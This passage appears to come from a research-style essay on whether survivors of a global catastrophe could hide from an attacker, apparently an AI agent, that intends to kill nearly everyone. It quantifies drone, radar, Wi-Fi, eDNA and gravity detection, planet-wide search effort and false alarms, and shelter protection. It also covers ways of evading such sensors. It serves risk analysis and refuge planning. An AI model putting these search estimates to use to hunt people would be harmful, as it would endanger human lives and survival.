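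They also filmed people in colour from a drone at several heights and counted how often a person was among the detector's 16 best guesses. From 117 metres, a person walking along a trail was among them in up to 92 per cent of frames, compared with 0 to 7.5 per cent for a person who kept still in earth-coloured clothes. This was one person at one site, so the exact figures mean little, but the gap is very large, and hiding this way needs no special equipment.

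Dumenčić and colleagues returned to Učka with 78 volunteers, who looked for markers over about 1.5 square kilometres while drones automatically searched for the volunteers. At pixel sizes of 2 to 2.5 centimetres, the detector found 68 per cent of people in one search and 37 per cent in another, down from 95 per cent earlier. The volunteers were not trying to hide, but the day was foggy and they were scattered over more varied ground than in the first trial, when most had walked along the same path.

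Detection software has done worse in real searches than in tests. Venkat and Anjali describe how Manzini and Murphy ran a detector over 18,759 video frames from the search for Patricia Wu-Murad, a hiker who disappeared in Japan. The detector had found 84 per cent of people in a standard test set, but here it missed searchers who were in the frames, labelled rocks and branches as people, and produced no useful lead. Venkat and Anjali also cite a case in which software looked for anything unusual in pictures that police had taken from about 300 metres above a forest, and more than 96 per cent of its alerts were false.

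Drones detect people better when they fly lower. *End-to-End Real-Time Drone-Based Person Detection Framework Using Deep Learning* (Sarmah, 2026) reports nearly complete detection at heights of 16 to 25 metres. But a drone that low photographs a much narrower strip of ground, and in most forests it would hit the trees.

Ordinary cameras are almost useless for finding people in the dark. *AegisBench* (2026) used optical models to simulate bad conditions in two standard sets of search-and-rescue pictures, and in simulated low light none of the three detectors it tested found anyone. An attacker could switch to thermal cameras at night, when the ground is cool and a body stands out best, and return to colour cameras on hot afternoons. Using both would prevent many of the misses caused by the time of day, but it would help much less in a forest, because leaves block both visible light and body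 heat.

Trees make thermal detection harder. *Drone-Based Thermal Imaging in the Detection of Wildlife Carcasses and Disease Management* reports that thermal drones detected dead animals on 97 per cent of flights over meadows, but only on 24 to 36 per cent of flights over forests. These rates don't carry over directly to people, because a living person is usually warmer than a carcass, and the drones detected only 14 per cent of fresh carcasses.

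A group at Johannes Kepler University in Linz, Austria, has developed a method called airborne optical sectioning that solves part of this problem. Someone walking past a hedge can often make out the garden behind it, because each step lets them see through different gaps. Similarly, a drone takes many pictures of a forest from different positions, and a computer lines them up so that each point on the forest floor falls in the same place in every picture. The leaves are closer to the camera, so they fall in a different place each time and blur away when the computer averages the pictures. A warm person on the ground appears in the same place each time and becomes clearer.

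The method works far better than ordinary thermal imaging. *Search and Rescue with Airborne Optical Sectioning* (2020) reports that it found 93 per cent of people in dense forest, and that 96 per cent of its detections were correct. *An autonomous drone for search and rescue in forests*, by Schedl, Kurmi and Bimber, reports that their drone found 38 of 42 hidden people in 17 field experiments, 30 of them while it followed flight paths set in advance. The people had to lie still, and the drone flew about 35 metres up at one metre per second, a slow walking pace. Over eight flights it covered about six hectares.

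Detecting moving people under trees takes several cameras at once. In *An autonomous drone swarm for detecting and tracking anomalies among dense vegetation* (Amala Arokia Nathan, Strand and colleagues, 2025), six drones flew as a swarm, sharing their pictures and moving to find better gaps in the trees. On average, they located targets to within 0.39 metres and found 95.9 per cent of them, and 93.2 per cent of their detections were correct. These averages come from three experiments, one of which tracked a car in open country and sparse forest, so the results for people under dense trees could be worse. The swarm also looks for whatever differs most from its surroundings and can't tell by itself whether that is a person or a deer. Because it needs gaps to see through, the method wouldn't detect people under a solid roof.

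A person carrying a phone is much easier to detect. In *Take Me Home, Wi-Fi Drone* (2026), one drone flew a zigzag over 16 hectares and discovered all five phones there in 13.5 minutes.

### Through walls

Radio waves pass through wood, plasterboard and brick, though each layer weakens them. A radar outside a building can therefore pick up people inside it, mainly because they move. Even someone asleep moves her chest by about five millimetres with every breath. The radar's signal travels to the chest and back, so a movement of distance d shifts the returning wave by

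phase change = 4π × d / wavelength.

At a wavelength of 10 centimetres, the echo's phase shifts by about 36 degrees, a tenth of a full cycle, which a radar can easily measure if the echo is strong enough. Furniture also produces echoes, but they don't shift, so the software can subtract them.

After the 2015 earthquake in Nepal, rescuers used FINDER, a suitcase-sized radar from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, to locate four men by their heartbeats under about three metres of brick and mud. But the rescuers already knew which collapsed buildings to check. The radar signal spreads out on the way to the person and again on the way back, so the echo weakens with the fourth power of the distance, and doubling the range takes sixteen times the power. A metal sheet or a thick layer of wet earth would stop most of the signal.

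Wi-Fi can do something similar with equipment already in the house. The signal between a router and, say, a television bounces off everything in the room, including people. Newer devices regularly send the router short reports, called beamforming feedback, on how the signal arrived, so that the router can aim it better. When a person moves, the reports change. *Path to Diversity* (2026), a guide to Wi-Fi sensing, cites studies that used these reports to count a crowd, track several people's breathing and identify a person. It also cites a study on the privacy risks of sending the reports unencrypted, which lets anyone nearby record them. *Enabling Versatile Human Sensing through Wi-Fi Beamforming Feedback* (2026) is also about sensing people with these reports.

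In the identity study, which a group at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology published in 2025, 197 volunteers walked through a Wi-Fi signal and software told them apart with nearly perfect accuracy. But the software was working in a familiar laboratory setting with people whose walks it had already recorded, and it could not have identified a stranger. Finding out only whether a house is empty would be easier, though an attacker would still need a working router and another device. Unplugging them would defeat the method, and a power cut would defeat it in every house in the district.

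### DNA in air and water

People shed skin, hair and saliva wherever they go, and laboratories can find DNA from these traces in a bottle of river water. Whitmore, McCauley and colleagues (2023), in *Inadvertent human genomic bycatch and intentional capture raise beneficial applications*, first noticed human DNA in samples they had taken to study sea turtles. Some wild water samples contained almost as much human DNA as turtle DNA.

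They then compared places with and without people, using a test that copies a chosen stretch of human DNA and measures how much there is. In Ireland they followed the Avoca river from the mountains to the sea. They found very little human DNA in a tributary above the highest houses and none in a well there, but plenty in the town of Arklow. In Florida, the test found human DNA in footprints on a beach and none in sand from an island closed to the public. It also found some in the air of rooms where people were working and none in empty rooms.

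The researchers also sequenced some samples, reading the DNA fragment by fragment. Samples from inhabited sites contained thousands of human DNA fragments, compared with 2 to 26 in those from uninhabited places and in blank controls. The ancestry shown by DNA from the footprints and room air matched that of the volunteers.

One river sample can cover a whole valley, because the valley's water runs past a single point. An attacker could use such samples to choose which valleys to search. A positive result wouldn't show where in the valley anyone was or whether they had already left. A negative result would be hard to trust, because Whitmore and colleagues compared towns with places that had hardly anyone, and so didn't establish how small a group a river sample would reveal. Five people who kept away from the water might add too little DNA to measure.

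Stray DNA could also cause false detections. *eDNAir*, an early test of collecting animal DNA from air, found human DNA in three of four control samples that should have contained none. If an attack killed most of the people in a valley, their DNA would remain in the river for some time, while the attacker was trying to find out whether anyone had survived.

DNA from air is even less useful for identifying someone. *Forensic identification using airDNA* notes that earlier forensic studies mostly obtained mixtures of several people's DNA, partial profiles or nothing, with one exception.

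### Under rock

A few metres of soil or rock block heat, light and most radio waves, but not gravity. A tunnel has less mass than the rock it replaced, so gravity is very slightly weaker above it.

For a long, straight tunnel the size of the effect follows from two steps. A long line of mass pulls with a strength of 2G times its mass per metre, divided by the distance, where G is the gravitational constant. A tunnel of radius R in rock of density ρ removes πR²ρ of mass per metre. At a depth z below the surface, the missing pull is therefore

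gravity signal = 2πGρR² / z.

Surveyors measure gravity signals from tunnels in microgals. Earth's gravity is about 980 million microgals. A tunnel with a radius of 2 metres, in rock with a density of 2.5 tonnes per cubic metre, produces a signal of about 21 microgals at a depth of 20 metres and about 4 microgals at 100 metres.

*Quantum sensing for gravity cartography* (Stray, Lamb and colleagues, 2022) reports that a University of Birmingham team used a new type of gravity sensor to detect a tunnel, two metres wide and two metres high, under a road between two tall buildings. The team already knew from building plans that the tunnel was there. The sensor drops two clouds of very cold atoms, one a metre above the other, and uses laser pulses to measure the difference in how they fall. Vibrations from traffic shake both measurements equally, so they cancel out. An ordinary gravimeter has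 to average vibrations away, which takes time. The team took readings every half metre along an 8.5-metre line, detected the tunnel with a signal eight times the noise, and put its centre at a depth of about 1.9 metres.

Deeper tunnels are harder to detect. The instrument measures how gravity changes with height, and a tunnel's effect on that change weakens with the square of the tunnel's depth. After ten minutes, the Birmingham instrument had an uncertainty of 20 eötvös, the unit for this change. The table applies the formula and its slope to the tunnel with a 2-metre radius.

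| Depth of the tunnel's centre | Gravity signal (microgals) | Change with height (eötvös) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 metres | 84 | 168 |
| 20 metres | 21 | 10 |
| 50 metres | 8 | 1.7 |
| 100 metres | 4 | 0.4 |

At 20 metres, the tunnel's signal is only half the instrument's uncertainty. Stray and colleagues expected sensors to become 10 to 100 times better within five to ten years, which would make the tunnel easy to detect at 20 metres. At 100 metres, its signal would still be between 0.2 and 2 times the improved sensors' uncertainty.

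Ordinary gravimeters look better suited to deep tunnels, because the signal they measure weakens more slowly with distance. Commercial ones have an uncertainty of about 2 to 6 microgals, according to the comparison Stray and colleagues give. In theory this is enough to detect the tunnel at 20 metres and borderline at 100. But changes in the ground also affect gravity. Rain that adds 10 centimetres of water to the soil raises gravity by about 4 microgals, as much as the tunnel at 100 metres lowers it. Hills, cellars and natural differences in the rock can have larger effects. Surveying is also slow, because a grid with points 10 metres apart has 10,000 points per square kilometre. At ten minutes per point, one instrument would need about 70 days to cover that area.

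In practice, people often find tunnels because someone tells them where to look. In 1978 a defector helped South Korea find one that North Korea had dug about 73 metres beneath the border. The tunnel is roughly two metres wide and high, and the formula gives it a gravity signal of less than 2 microgals.

Sensors can more easily detect what goes in and out of an underground site. A hundred people give off 10 kilowatts of heat, before counting lights and machines. Rock conducts heat so slowly that the warmth would take more than ten years to spread through 20 metres and about three centuries to spread through 100 metres. But a shelter that vents its heat through a duct has a warm spot at the outlet, which a thermal drone could detect on a cold night. The duct also releases about 100 kilograms of carbon dioxide a day. It might release DNA too, since *eDNAir* detected DNA from mole-rats in the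 air outside their burrows. The people inside could close the ducts for a while, but heat and carbon dioxide would then build up in the shelter.

Building a bunker leaves traces long before anyone moves in. Digging a tunnel 100 metres long and 2 metres in radius produces about 3,100 tonnes of broken rock, or some 160 loads for a 20-tonne truck. The heap and the road to it appear in satellite images, which companies keep for years, so an attacker could check what a hillside looked like during the digging. The builders of the Greenbrier bunker avoided suspicion by adding a new wing to the hotel at the same time, which explained the trucks and concrete.

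Even so, a journalist exposed the Greenbrier bunker without using any sensor. Builders, suppliers and former staff know about a bunker, and planning offices, electricity companies and banks may have records of it. An attacker with access to those records could find many sites without surveying any rock. Food deliveries can show whether a site is in use, though a year's food for a hundred people weighs only about 20 tonnes, which a few trucks can bring in a day. Natural caves have no building records or heaps of excavated rock. A small group in an unmapped cave with natural airflow and no machinery would be harder to find than a group in most purpose-built bunkers.

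### Under the sea

Seawater blocks most of the signals that reveal people on land. Even in clear water, almost no sunlight remains below 200 metres, and the radio waves that phones use fade within centimetres. A submarine's crew and reactor produce plenty of heat, but Turchin and Green point out in *Aquatic refuges for surviving a global catastrophe* that the surrounding ocean is an excellent coolant. Sound travels much farther, sometimes hundreds of kilometres, so navies mainly listen for submarines, though the quietest are barely louder than the sea around them. A searcher can also send out pulses of sound and listen for echoes, but this reveals the searcher's position to the submarine's crew.

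Experts disagree about how long submarines will stay hidden. In 2020 a group at the Australian National University judged that navies would probably be able to find submarines almost anywhere in the oceans by the 2050s. Its argument is that underwater drones are getting cheaper and computers are getting better at combining many signals, such as sound, magnetism and disturbed water, that are too faint to be convincing alone.

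Sceptics reply that submarine builders will also improve their designs, with quieter engines and decoys, and that every new sensor adds false alarms from whales, wrecks and waves. Navies keep their submarines' noise levels and their best detection ranges secret, so outsiders can't check either side's claims.

A submarine's steel hull disturbs the Earth's magnetic field, and aircraft have used this to hunt submarines since the Second World War, at ranges of up to about a kilometre. Like the heart's field, the disturbance falls with the cube of the distance, so a sensor a thousand times more sensitive has only ten times the range, and less if natural magnetic noise interferes. Australian Defence Magazine's *Quantum Sensor Detects Shipwreck in ASCA-Funded Demonstration* (2026) describes a field trial in which a quantum sensor on a drone detected an underwater shipwreck. This is real progress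 outside the laboratory, but a submarine, unlike a wreck, can move between the drone's passes.

Turchin and Green guess that 35 to 70 nuclear submarines are at sea at any moment. With crews of 100 to 155, they would carry roughly 3,500 to 11,000 people, so submariners alone could keep the world population above the forecasting tournament's extinction threshold of 5,000 until their food ran out. An attacker might not have to search the open ocean for them, because satellites can photograph the ports they left from and most crews would have to come up for food within a few months.

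## Searching the whole planet

A sensor that can detect a person still has to pass close to her, and outside Antarctica she could be anywhere on 135 million square kilometres of land. Search theory is the branch of mathematics used to calculate how much effort such a search takes. It began in the Second World War, when Bernard Koopman and his colleagues in the US Navy's Antisubmarine Warfare Operations Research Group sought better ways to find enemy submarines. According to Richardson's *Search Theory*, the group had established many of the field's basic ideas, including sweep width, by the spring of 1942.

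### The random-search formula

Koopman's simplest formula describes a searcher who moves at random. It assumes that the target is equally likely to be anywhere in the area, that each stretch of the searcher's path is independent of the others, and that the sensor finds everything within its sweep width and nothing beyond it.

Let W be the sweep width, v the sensor's speed, t the time spent searching and A the area. During a very short time dt, the sensor sweeps a patch of size Wv dt, and the chance that a particular person is in that patch is Wv dt / A. If Q is the chance that the searcher has not yet found her, then Q changes by

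dQ = −Q × (Wv / A) dt.

A quantity that always shrinks in proportion to its own size decays exponentially, so Q = exp(−Wvt / A). The chance that the searcher has found her is therefore

P = 1 − exp(−Wvt / A).

Search planners call the fraction Wvt / A the coverage. At a coverage of 1, the sensor has swept an area as large as the region but has found only 63 per cent of the people in it. Its path has crossed itself many times, so it has covered some of the ground two or three times and missed 37 per cent of it.

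A sensor with a sweep width of 100 metres, flying at 54 kilometres per hour, sweeps 5.4 square kilometres an hour. It would need 25 million hours to reach a coverage of 1 over all the land outside Antarctica, and about 3 billion people would remain unfound. The forecasting tournament's threshold for extinction is fewer than 5,000 survivors, so the attacker could miss only about 6 in every 10 million of the world's 8.2 billion people. That requires a coverage of ln(8.2 billion / 5,000), or 14.3, which takes about 358 million sensor-hours. A million sensors could do this in 15 days of continuous work, and ten thousand would need about four years.

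Finding people in the open is therefore physically possible, and the barrier is industrial capacity. A million drones is a plausible number. Ukraine alone built more than that in 2024, though most were cheap, single-use attack drones. Small drones also spend more time charging than flying, so keeping a million in the air would take several million, plus chargers and repair shops on every continent.

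Forests would add a lot to the search time. The Linz group's drone, which can detect people through gaps in the leaves, flew at one metre per second. At that speed, a drone sweeping a strip 30 metres wide would cover about 0.1 square kilometres an hour, a fiftieth of what the sensor in the example covers. Searching the world's roughly 40 million square kilometres of forest to the same standard would take about 5.3 billion sensor-hours, or seven months for a million drones.

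An attacker could save time by flying in parallel lines. The U.S. Coast Guard's *The Theory of Search* covers two models of this. In the definite-range model, the sensor detects everything out to a fixed distance, so lines spaced one sweep width apart, which give a coverage of 1, find everybody. Real sensors get worse with distance, so in the inverse-cube model the chance of noticing something at any instant falls with the cube of its distance. The same spacing then finds about 79 per cent of people, and the attacker needs a coverage of about 4 to miss fewer than 5,000. That takes 100 million sensor-hours, less than a third of what a random search takes.

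Knowing where most people live shortens the search only modestly. Suppose 99 per cent of people live on a tenth of the land. To search most efficiently, the agent always looks where it is most likely to find someone. It searches the crowded tenth until the people remaining there are as thinly spread as those elsewhere, then searches everywhere. By the random-search formula, it reaches the 5,000 mark after about 262 million sensor-hours, a saving of just 27 per cent, because the other nine tenths of the land start with 82 million people and still need a coverage of nearly 10.

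### People whom no pass will find

All these figures assume that another pass always has some chance of success. Suppose instead that one person in 100,000 is somewhere the sensor cannot see, such as a cave or a cellar. If h is this hidden share and c the coverage, then

people missed = N × [h + (1 − h) × exp(−c)].

The second term shrinks towards zero as the search goes on, but the first one never changes. With 8.2 billion people, it is 82,000.

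| Coverage | Sensor-hours | People missed if the sensor can see everyone | People missed if 1 in 100,000 is out of its sight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 25 million | 3.0 billion | 3.0 billion |
| 5 | 125 million | 55 million | 55 million |
| 10 | 250 million | 372,000 | 454,000 |
| 14.3 | 358 million | 5,000 | 87,000 |
| 30 | 750 million | fewer than 1 | 82,000 |

Up to a coverage of 5 the two columns look the same, so an attacker could do most of its search without noticing the problem. Assuming one in 100,000 is also generous to the attacker, because roofs hide a far larger share of people from a drone at any given moment.

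To find the 82,000, the attacker would need another kind of sensor, and those that work through walls or rock are much slower. A gravity sensor takes about 70 days to survey a square kilometre, so a million of them would take about 26 years to survey the world's land once. The attacker would therefore first have to narrow the search to a few hillsides.

The attacker also has to decide when to stop. If it does not trust the census, it can estimate the population by searching twice and comparing the two lists of people found, as biologists do to count fish. If the searches find n₁ and n₂ people, and m people are on both lists, the estimated total is n₁ × n₂ / m. In a valley with 900 people in the open and 100 in a cave, suppose each search finds nine tenths of those in the open, or 810 people, and nobody in the cave. If 729 people are on both lists, the estimate is 810 × 810 / 729 = 900, which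 leaves out the 100 people in the cave. The method fails here because it assumes that people missed by one search are no more likely than anyone else to be missed by the other, and both searches miss everyone in the cave.

Some people are detectable only now and then, for instance when they light a fire or call to each other. In *Deriving Effective Sweep Width for Intermittent Signals*, Brintzenhofe notes that planners usually calculate sweep width as if the target signalled constantly, and derives a method for signals that come and go. For example, suppose a microphone can pick up a shout from up to 300 metres away, and each person shouts once an hour on average. If people shouted without pause, a microphone moving at 54 kilometres per hour would sweep about 32 square kilometres an hour. With one shout an hour, it effectively sweeps about 0.28 square kilometres an hour. Flying faster does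 not help, because the microphone passes over more ground but spends less time within earshot of each place.

### People who move

Wandering makes little difference to a random search but does more to weaken an orderly one, because people can walk from unsearched ground onto ground the drones have already searched. Suppose a perfect sensor searches the world strip by strip and one person in a thousand evades it this way. The first pass misses 8.2 million people and the second 8,200, so the attacker needs a third. If the same people evade every pass because they have learned the drones' timetable, further passes won't find them.

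In 1965 Rufus Isaacs posed a mathematical game about evading a search, in which a monster hunts a princess in a completely dark room. Shmuel Gal solved it in the late 1970s. The princess should go to a random spot, stay there for a time that is neither too short nor too long, and then go to another random spot. The monster can then do little better than search at random. Unlike the princess, real fugitives are easier to detect when they move. Venkat and Anjali's drone detected a walking person far more often than one who kept still.

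Delay after a sighting matters a great deal. Suppose a drone arrives T hours after somebody has seen a person walking at speed u in an unknown direction. She could by then be anywhere in a circle of area πu²T², and the circle keeps growing while the drone searches it. Adding up the coverage over all later time gives Wv / (πu²T), which is finite, so even an endless search finds her with a probability of only

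P = 1 − exp(−Wv / (πu²T)).

If she walks at 3 kilometres per hour and the drone from the earlier example arrives after one hour, the probability of finding her is 17 per cent. Ten drones would raise it to 85 per cent, but if they arrived after ten hours, it would be 17 per cent again. Nobody walks away forever, so a patient searcher has better odds than this, but a sighting quickly becomes less useful.

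### False alarms

Detection software also reports people who are not there. If it raises one false alarm for every 100 square kilometres, a single pass over the land produces 1.35 million of them. If 100,000 people are still in hiding, a random pass detects about 63,000, so about 4.5 per cent of all alarms are real. That share falls as fewer people remain, to about 0.2 per cent when 5,000 are left.

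At that rate the attacker could check every alarm. At ten minutes each, the checks would take 225,000 hours, less than 1 per cent of the time the pass takes. But detectors in published tests raise false alarms far more often. The standard detector that Venkat and Anjali tested raised about one for every seven pictures. If each picture covers a hectare, a pass over the world's land would produce about 1.9 billion false alarms, and checking them would take thirteen times as long as the pass.

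An attacker might skip the checking and strike at every alarm, but it would then use nearly all its weapons on rocks and deer and lose track of how many people it had killed. It would take fewer resources to ignore alarms that keep coming from the same spot, because boulders don't move, but the software would then also ignore anyone who had settled there before the first pass.

### An airliner on the seabed

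Malaysia Airlines flight MH370 disappeared on 8 March 2014 with 239 people on board, and nobody has found the wreck. In some ways the wreck should be easier to find than a person, because it is large, made of metal, and has probably stayed in one place since the crash. Satellite data indicated that the plane had flown to the far south of the Indian Ocean, and debris later washed up on islands and on the coast of East Africa (KIOS, *12 years on, renewed hunt for missing Malaysia Airlines flight comes up*, 2026).

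Malaysia, China and Australia searched about 120,000 square kilometres for the wreck of flight MH370 before giving up in January 2017. Ocean Infinity, a marine robotics company, searched again in 2018 and found nothing. It then agreed to search a new area of 15,000 square kilometres for 70 million dollars, payable only if it finds the wreck. Malaysian investigators said that by January 2026 it had surveyed about 7,571 square kilometres in 28 working days (Malay Mail, *New MH370 search in southern Indian Ocean yields no clues*, 2026). At that rate, about 270 square kilometres a day, the rest should take another four weeks of tolerable weather. The relatives' group expected the ship to resume work on 6 December 2026 (ABC Color, *Familias de desaparecidos en el vuelo MH370 dicen que la búsqueda se*, 2026).

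The wreck may lie outside the searched areas, or a vehicle may have passed over it without detecting it. To weigh these possibilities, searchers use Bayesian search theory. They draw a map of how likely the target is to be in each place, search the most promising places, and lower the probability of a place each time they search it and find nothing. If an area had a probability p of containing the wreck, and a search there would detect it with probability d, then after a failed search

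new probability = p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)].

With p at 70 per cent and d at 90 per cent, the area's probability drops to 19 per cent. If d is really 50 per cent, the area's probability drops only to 54 per cent, and the searcher should probably stay.

A searcher who overestimates how well its sensor works will therefore leave an area too early. After an Air France airliner fell into the Atlantic in 2009, ships listened for the beacons on its flight recorders, heard nothing, and moved on. Analysts later recalculated where the wreck was likely to be, allowing for the chance that both beacons had failed. This made it much more likely that the wreck lay in waters the ships had already covered, and in 2011 a new search found it there within about a week.

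Something similar could have happened with MH370. Antena 3's *Acum 12 ani, avionul MH370 a dispărut fără urmă*, which retells an article in Popular Mechanics, reports that the underwater vehicle in the first search could not go below about 4,000 metres, and that parts of the area were much deeper. If the wreck was there, failing to find it would be a correlated miss. The vehicles Ocean Infinity used in 2018 could reach 6,000 metres and also found nothing, so depth alone may not explain why the wreck hasn't been found.

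The map can also be wrong, and experts disagree about the one for MH370. *The true detection probability versus the subjective detection probability* (2026) distinguishes the chance of success that a planner calculates from the true chance. It proves that merging competing maps into one and searching from that can give a lower true chance of success than a plan that combines the best searches for each map. It also proves that the true chance approaches certainty as search time grows without limit, which can hold only if the sensor can detect the target where it actually lies.

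MH370 does not show that people could hide equally well. The wreck lies under kilometres of water in one of the stormiest parts of the ocean, and the latest search had only 28 working days. People in hiding, unlike a wreck, would also have to come out for food.

### Four years in the bush

Tom Phillips took his three young children from the family farm at Marokopa, in rural New Zealand, in December 2021 and hid with them for almost four years. They apparently never went far from home (Boston 25 News, *Inquiry into New Zealand man who hid his kids in forest*), but police did not know this at the time. Reports came in from all over the country, and a core team of about six officers had to assess them (Sherwood 2025, *Operation Curly*). Police could not be sure that all four were alive and still in the district until October 2024, when pig hunters filmed them walking near Marokopa.

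*Police release further detail about search for Phillips family* (New Zealand Police, 2025) lists thermal imagery, motion-activated cameras, military helicopters and drones among the searchers' equipment. The drones flew for 111 hours over two weeks in April 2025. In that time, a drone with the sensor in the worked example would sweep about 600 square kilometres of open ground, the area of a circle with a radius of 14 kilometres. But dense bush hid the steep ground from almost every angle, and the drones found no camp.

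The police say this was because the family kept moving. That would explain why the drones missed the people, but some of the camps stayed in place. Weeks after Phillips died, local search and rescue staff found two large camps with partly buried structures under thick vegetation. New Zealand Police's *Further campsites found in Phillips investigation* (2025) describes them as probably the family's main bases. If these camps existed in April and the drones flew over them, the vegetation caused a correlated miss, so more flying hours would have made little difference.

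Some detections came to nothing because nobody followed them up. On 28 May 2023 a woman living on the main road to Marokopa phoned the police about a man who had asked her for help with a stranded car. She had seen a girl and other children with it, and her mother-in-law thought the man was Phillips. The police sent a unit, diverted it to another call, and closed the report 90 minutes after her call. An officer who thought the report worth checking emailed a colleague, who was on leave and read the message nine days later. The police did not connect the sighting with Phillips until September. News Wire's *Tom Phillips inquiry finds agencies could have brought the children home sooner* (2026) gives this account from the report of a public inquiry.

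Senior officers told the inquiry that sightings had been coming in from everywhere. If so, false alarms would have made a real one hard to pick out, as they would in a search of the whole planet. The inquiry rejected this explanation because there had been only a handful of sightings in the previous four months. The police accept that they missed an opportunity but deny that following it up would have changed the outcome. After the children's recovery, the car was found at the bottom of a bank near two of the family's camps, so searching for it could at least have brought officers close.

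Police finally located Phillips because he went out to steal supplies. At about 2.20 am on 8 September 2025, a member of the public saw him breaking into a warehouse in Piopio and called the police. An officer tracked his quad bike out of town, and a colleague laid spikes on the road ahead. Phillips shot and badly wounded the officer who had laid the spikes, and another officer then shot Phillips dead. The Independent Police Conduct Authority gives this account in *Police shooting of Tom Phillips justified* (2026), and also found that the officers on the road had never seen the plan the police had written for such a sighting. Lee reports in *Tom Phillips* that one of the children was with Phillips and told the police where to look for the other two. Officers found them that afternoon.

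One of the investigators told Sherwood that Phillips had to get lucky every time, whereas the police had to get lucky only once. If each trip for supplies carries a 2 per cent risk of discovery, the risk over 50 trips is

1 − 0.98⁵⁰ = 64 per cent,

and over 200 trips, about one a week for four years, it is 98 per cent. The 2 per cent is only an illustration, but the sum explains why a full larder protects a hidden group better than a slightly better hiding place. Phillips also had help. The police believe that a small number of people assisted him at different stages, which probably saved him some trips but gave several outsiders the power to betray him.

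The Otago Daily Times' *‘Deeply sorry’* reports the inquiry's finding that police should have sought surveillance warrants, used hidden road cameras and offered a reward earlier. The police also limited their search on purpose. Sherwood quotes the lead detective as saying that sending hundreds of people through the bush would have ended in deaths, but that risk would not have deterred an attacker that wanted the family dead. At six detectives for every four fugitives, an attacker would need about 123,000 detectives to pursue 82,000 hidden people, fewer than the number of police officers in some countries.

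The case also became famous because it took so long. Police find most missing people quickly, and few outsiders hear about it, so well-known manhunts make hiding look easier than it usually is. People who hid successfully without anyone looking for them leave no record, so nobody knows how many there are.

Phillips was located because he broke into a warehouse in a functioning town, where a witness saw him and had a phone and someone to call. After a global attack that had killed nearly everyone, there would also be very few witnesses left to report survivors, who could take food from an abandoned warehouse unseen.

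## What a shelter keeps out

People can die of fallout or an infection even if no attacker has found them. A shelter needs a separate defence against each danger. Thick walls weaken radiation but don't stop a virus that somebody brings in, and a good air filter doesn't help once a blast has torn off the door.

### Blast

An explosion sends out a wave of compressed air. Engineers measure its strength by its overpressure, the rise in air pressure above normal. An overpressure of about 35 kilopascals, a third of normal air pressure, destroys most houses. Swiss household shelters have to withstand 100 kilopascals. On a door two metres high and 80 centimetres wide, that pressure exerts a force of 160,000 newtons, equal to the weight of about 16 tonnes. The frame and hinges have to hold too, and valves in the air pipes must snap shut before the wave gets through.

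The energy of a blast spreads through a volume, so the distance at which it produces a given overpressure grows only with the cube root of the bomb's size. A one-megaton bomb that explodes on the ground produces 100 kilopascals about 2.6 kilometres away, so for other sizes

distance = 2.6 km × (megatons)^(1/3).

For 12 megatons, the formula gives 6 kilometres. Beckstead repeats a claim that Swiss law requires shelters to withstand 12 megatons at 700 metres, which cannot be right, because a house that close would be inside the fireball. The claim may confuse megatons with kilotons, since the formula gives 600 metres for 12 kilotons.

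Shelters with these ratings protect people some distance from the target. If the shelter is the target, an attacker can use a bigger weapon or strike again. Depth helps, because rock weakens the shock, but even a deep site needs entrances and air shafts. In June 2025 American bombers dropped twelve 13.6-tonne bombs on Fordow, a uranium plant that Iran had built inside a mountain, and aimed them at two ventilation shafts.

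### Fallout

A nuclear explosion near the ground sucks up soil, which falls back over the following hours as radioactive dust. The dust emits gamma rays that pass through walls and weaken on the way. Roughly 6 centimetres of concrete or 9 centimetres of packed earth stops half of them, and the next layer of the same thickness stops half of the rest. For a shelter with the same cover on every side,

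protection factor = 2^(thickness / halving thickness).

Fallout is a mixture of many radioactive substances, and the short-lived ones disappear first, so the radiation drops quickly at the start and slowly later. A standard rule is that the dose rate falls as time to the power −1.2, which means that it drops to a tenth whenever the time since the explosion grows sevenfold. Suppose the rate one hour after the explosion is 10 gray an hour. (The gray is the unit of absorbed radiation, and about 4 gray in a short time kills half of the people who get no treatment.) The rate is then about 1 gray an hour after 7 hours and 0.1 after 49. Someone who stayed outdoors from the first hour on would receive a total of

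∫₁^∞ 10 × t^(−1.2) dt = 10 / 0.2 = 50 gray.

| Protection factor | Packed earth | Concrete | Total dose indoors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (outdoors) | none | none | 50 gray |
| 10 | 30 cm | 20 cm | 5 gray |
| 40 | 48 cm | 32 cm | 1.25 gray |
| 1,000 | 90 cm | 60 cm | 0.05 gray |

A radiation dose of 1.25 gray makes some people ill but kills few, and 0.05 gray slightly raises the risk of cancer. In these extreme conditions, people who would probably die under 30 centimetres of earth would probably survive under 48.

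Thick walls protect much less if radiation comes in through the entrance. If an opening admits 1 per cent of the outdoor radiation, a shelter's protection factor drops from 1,000 to about 90. Builders put right-angled bends in the entrance passage because gamma rays travel in straight lines and only a small fraction scatter round a corner.

People can also undo the protection by leaving early. An hour outdoors between the seventh and eighth hours would add 0.9 gray, about 18 times as much as the whole stay in the best shelter in the table. After two weeks the rate outdoors has fallen to about 0.009 gray an hour, so short trips are possible. But by the same rule, 31 per cent of the 50 gray is still to come, and anyone who moved back outdoors permanently would receive about half of that within the first year. The rule somewhat exaggerates the later doses, since rain washes dust away and the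 radiation fades faster after about six months.

Fallout shelters could save millions of lives, though humanity's survival probably wouldn't depend on them. Beckstead cites a 1979 estimate by the US Office of Technology Assessment that an all-out nuclear war would kill 35 to 77 per cent of Americans and 20 to 40 per cent of Russians within 30 days.

### Air in a closed room

The simplest way to keep out dust, smoke and germs is to close every opening, but the carbon dioxide people breathe out then builds up inside. A person sitting quietly produces about 20 litres an hour. With 10 cubic metres of air for each person, the concentration rises by 0.2 percentage points an hour and reaches 3 per cent after about 15 hours. At that level people breathe harder and get headaches, and at around 10 per cent they lose consciousness. Oxygen falls only from 21 to about 17 per cent in the same 15 hours,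 so carbon dioxide limits how long people can stay sealed in.

A shelter can last longer by removing the carbon dioxide chemically, as submarines do. Soda lime, a common absorbent, takes up roughly a quarter of its own weight in practice, so each person needs about 4 kilograms a day, and a hundred people need more than five tonnes for two weeks. Most shelters bring in filtered air instead. Once the ventilation is running, the concentration settles at

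indoor CO₂ = outdoor CO₂ + (CO₂ breathed out per hour / fresh air per hour).

Swiss shelters supply 3 cubic metres of filtered air per person per hour, which keeps carbon dioxide at about 0.7 per cent. If the power fails, occupants can turn the fan with a hand crank.

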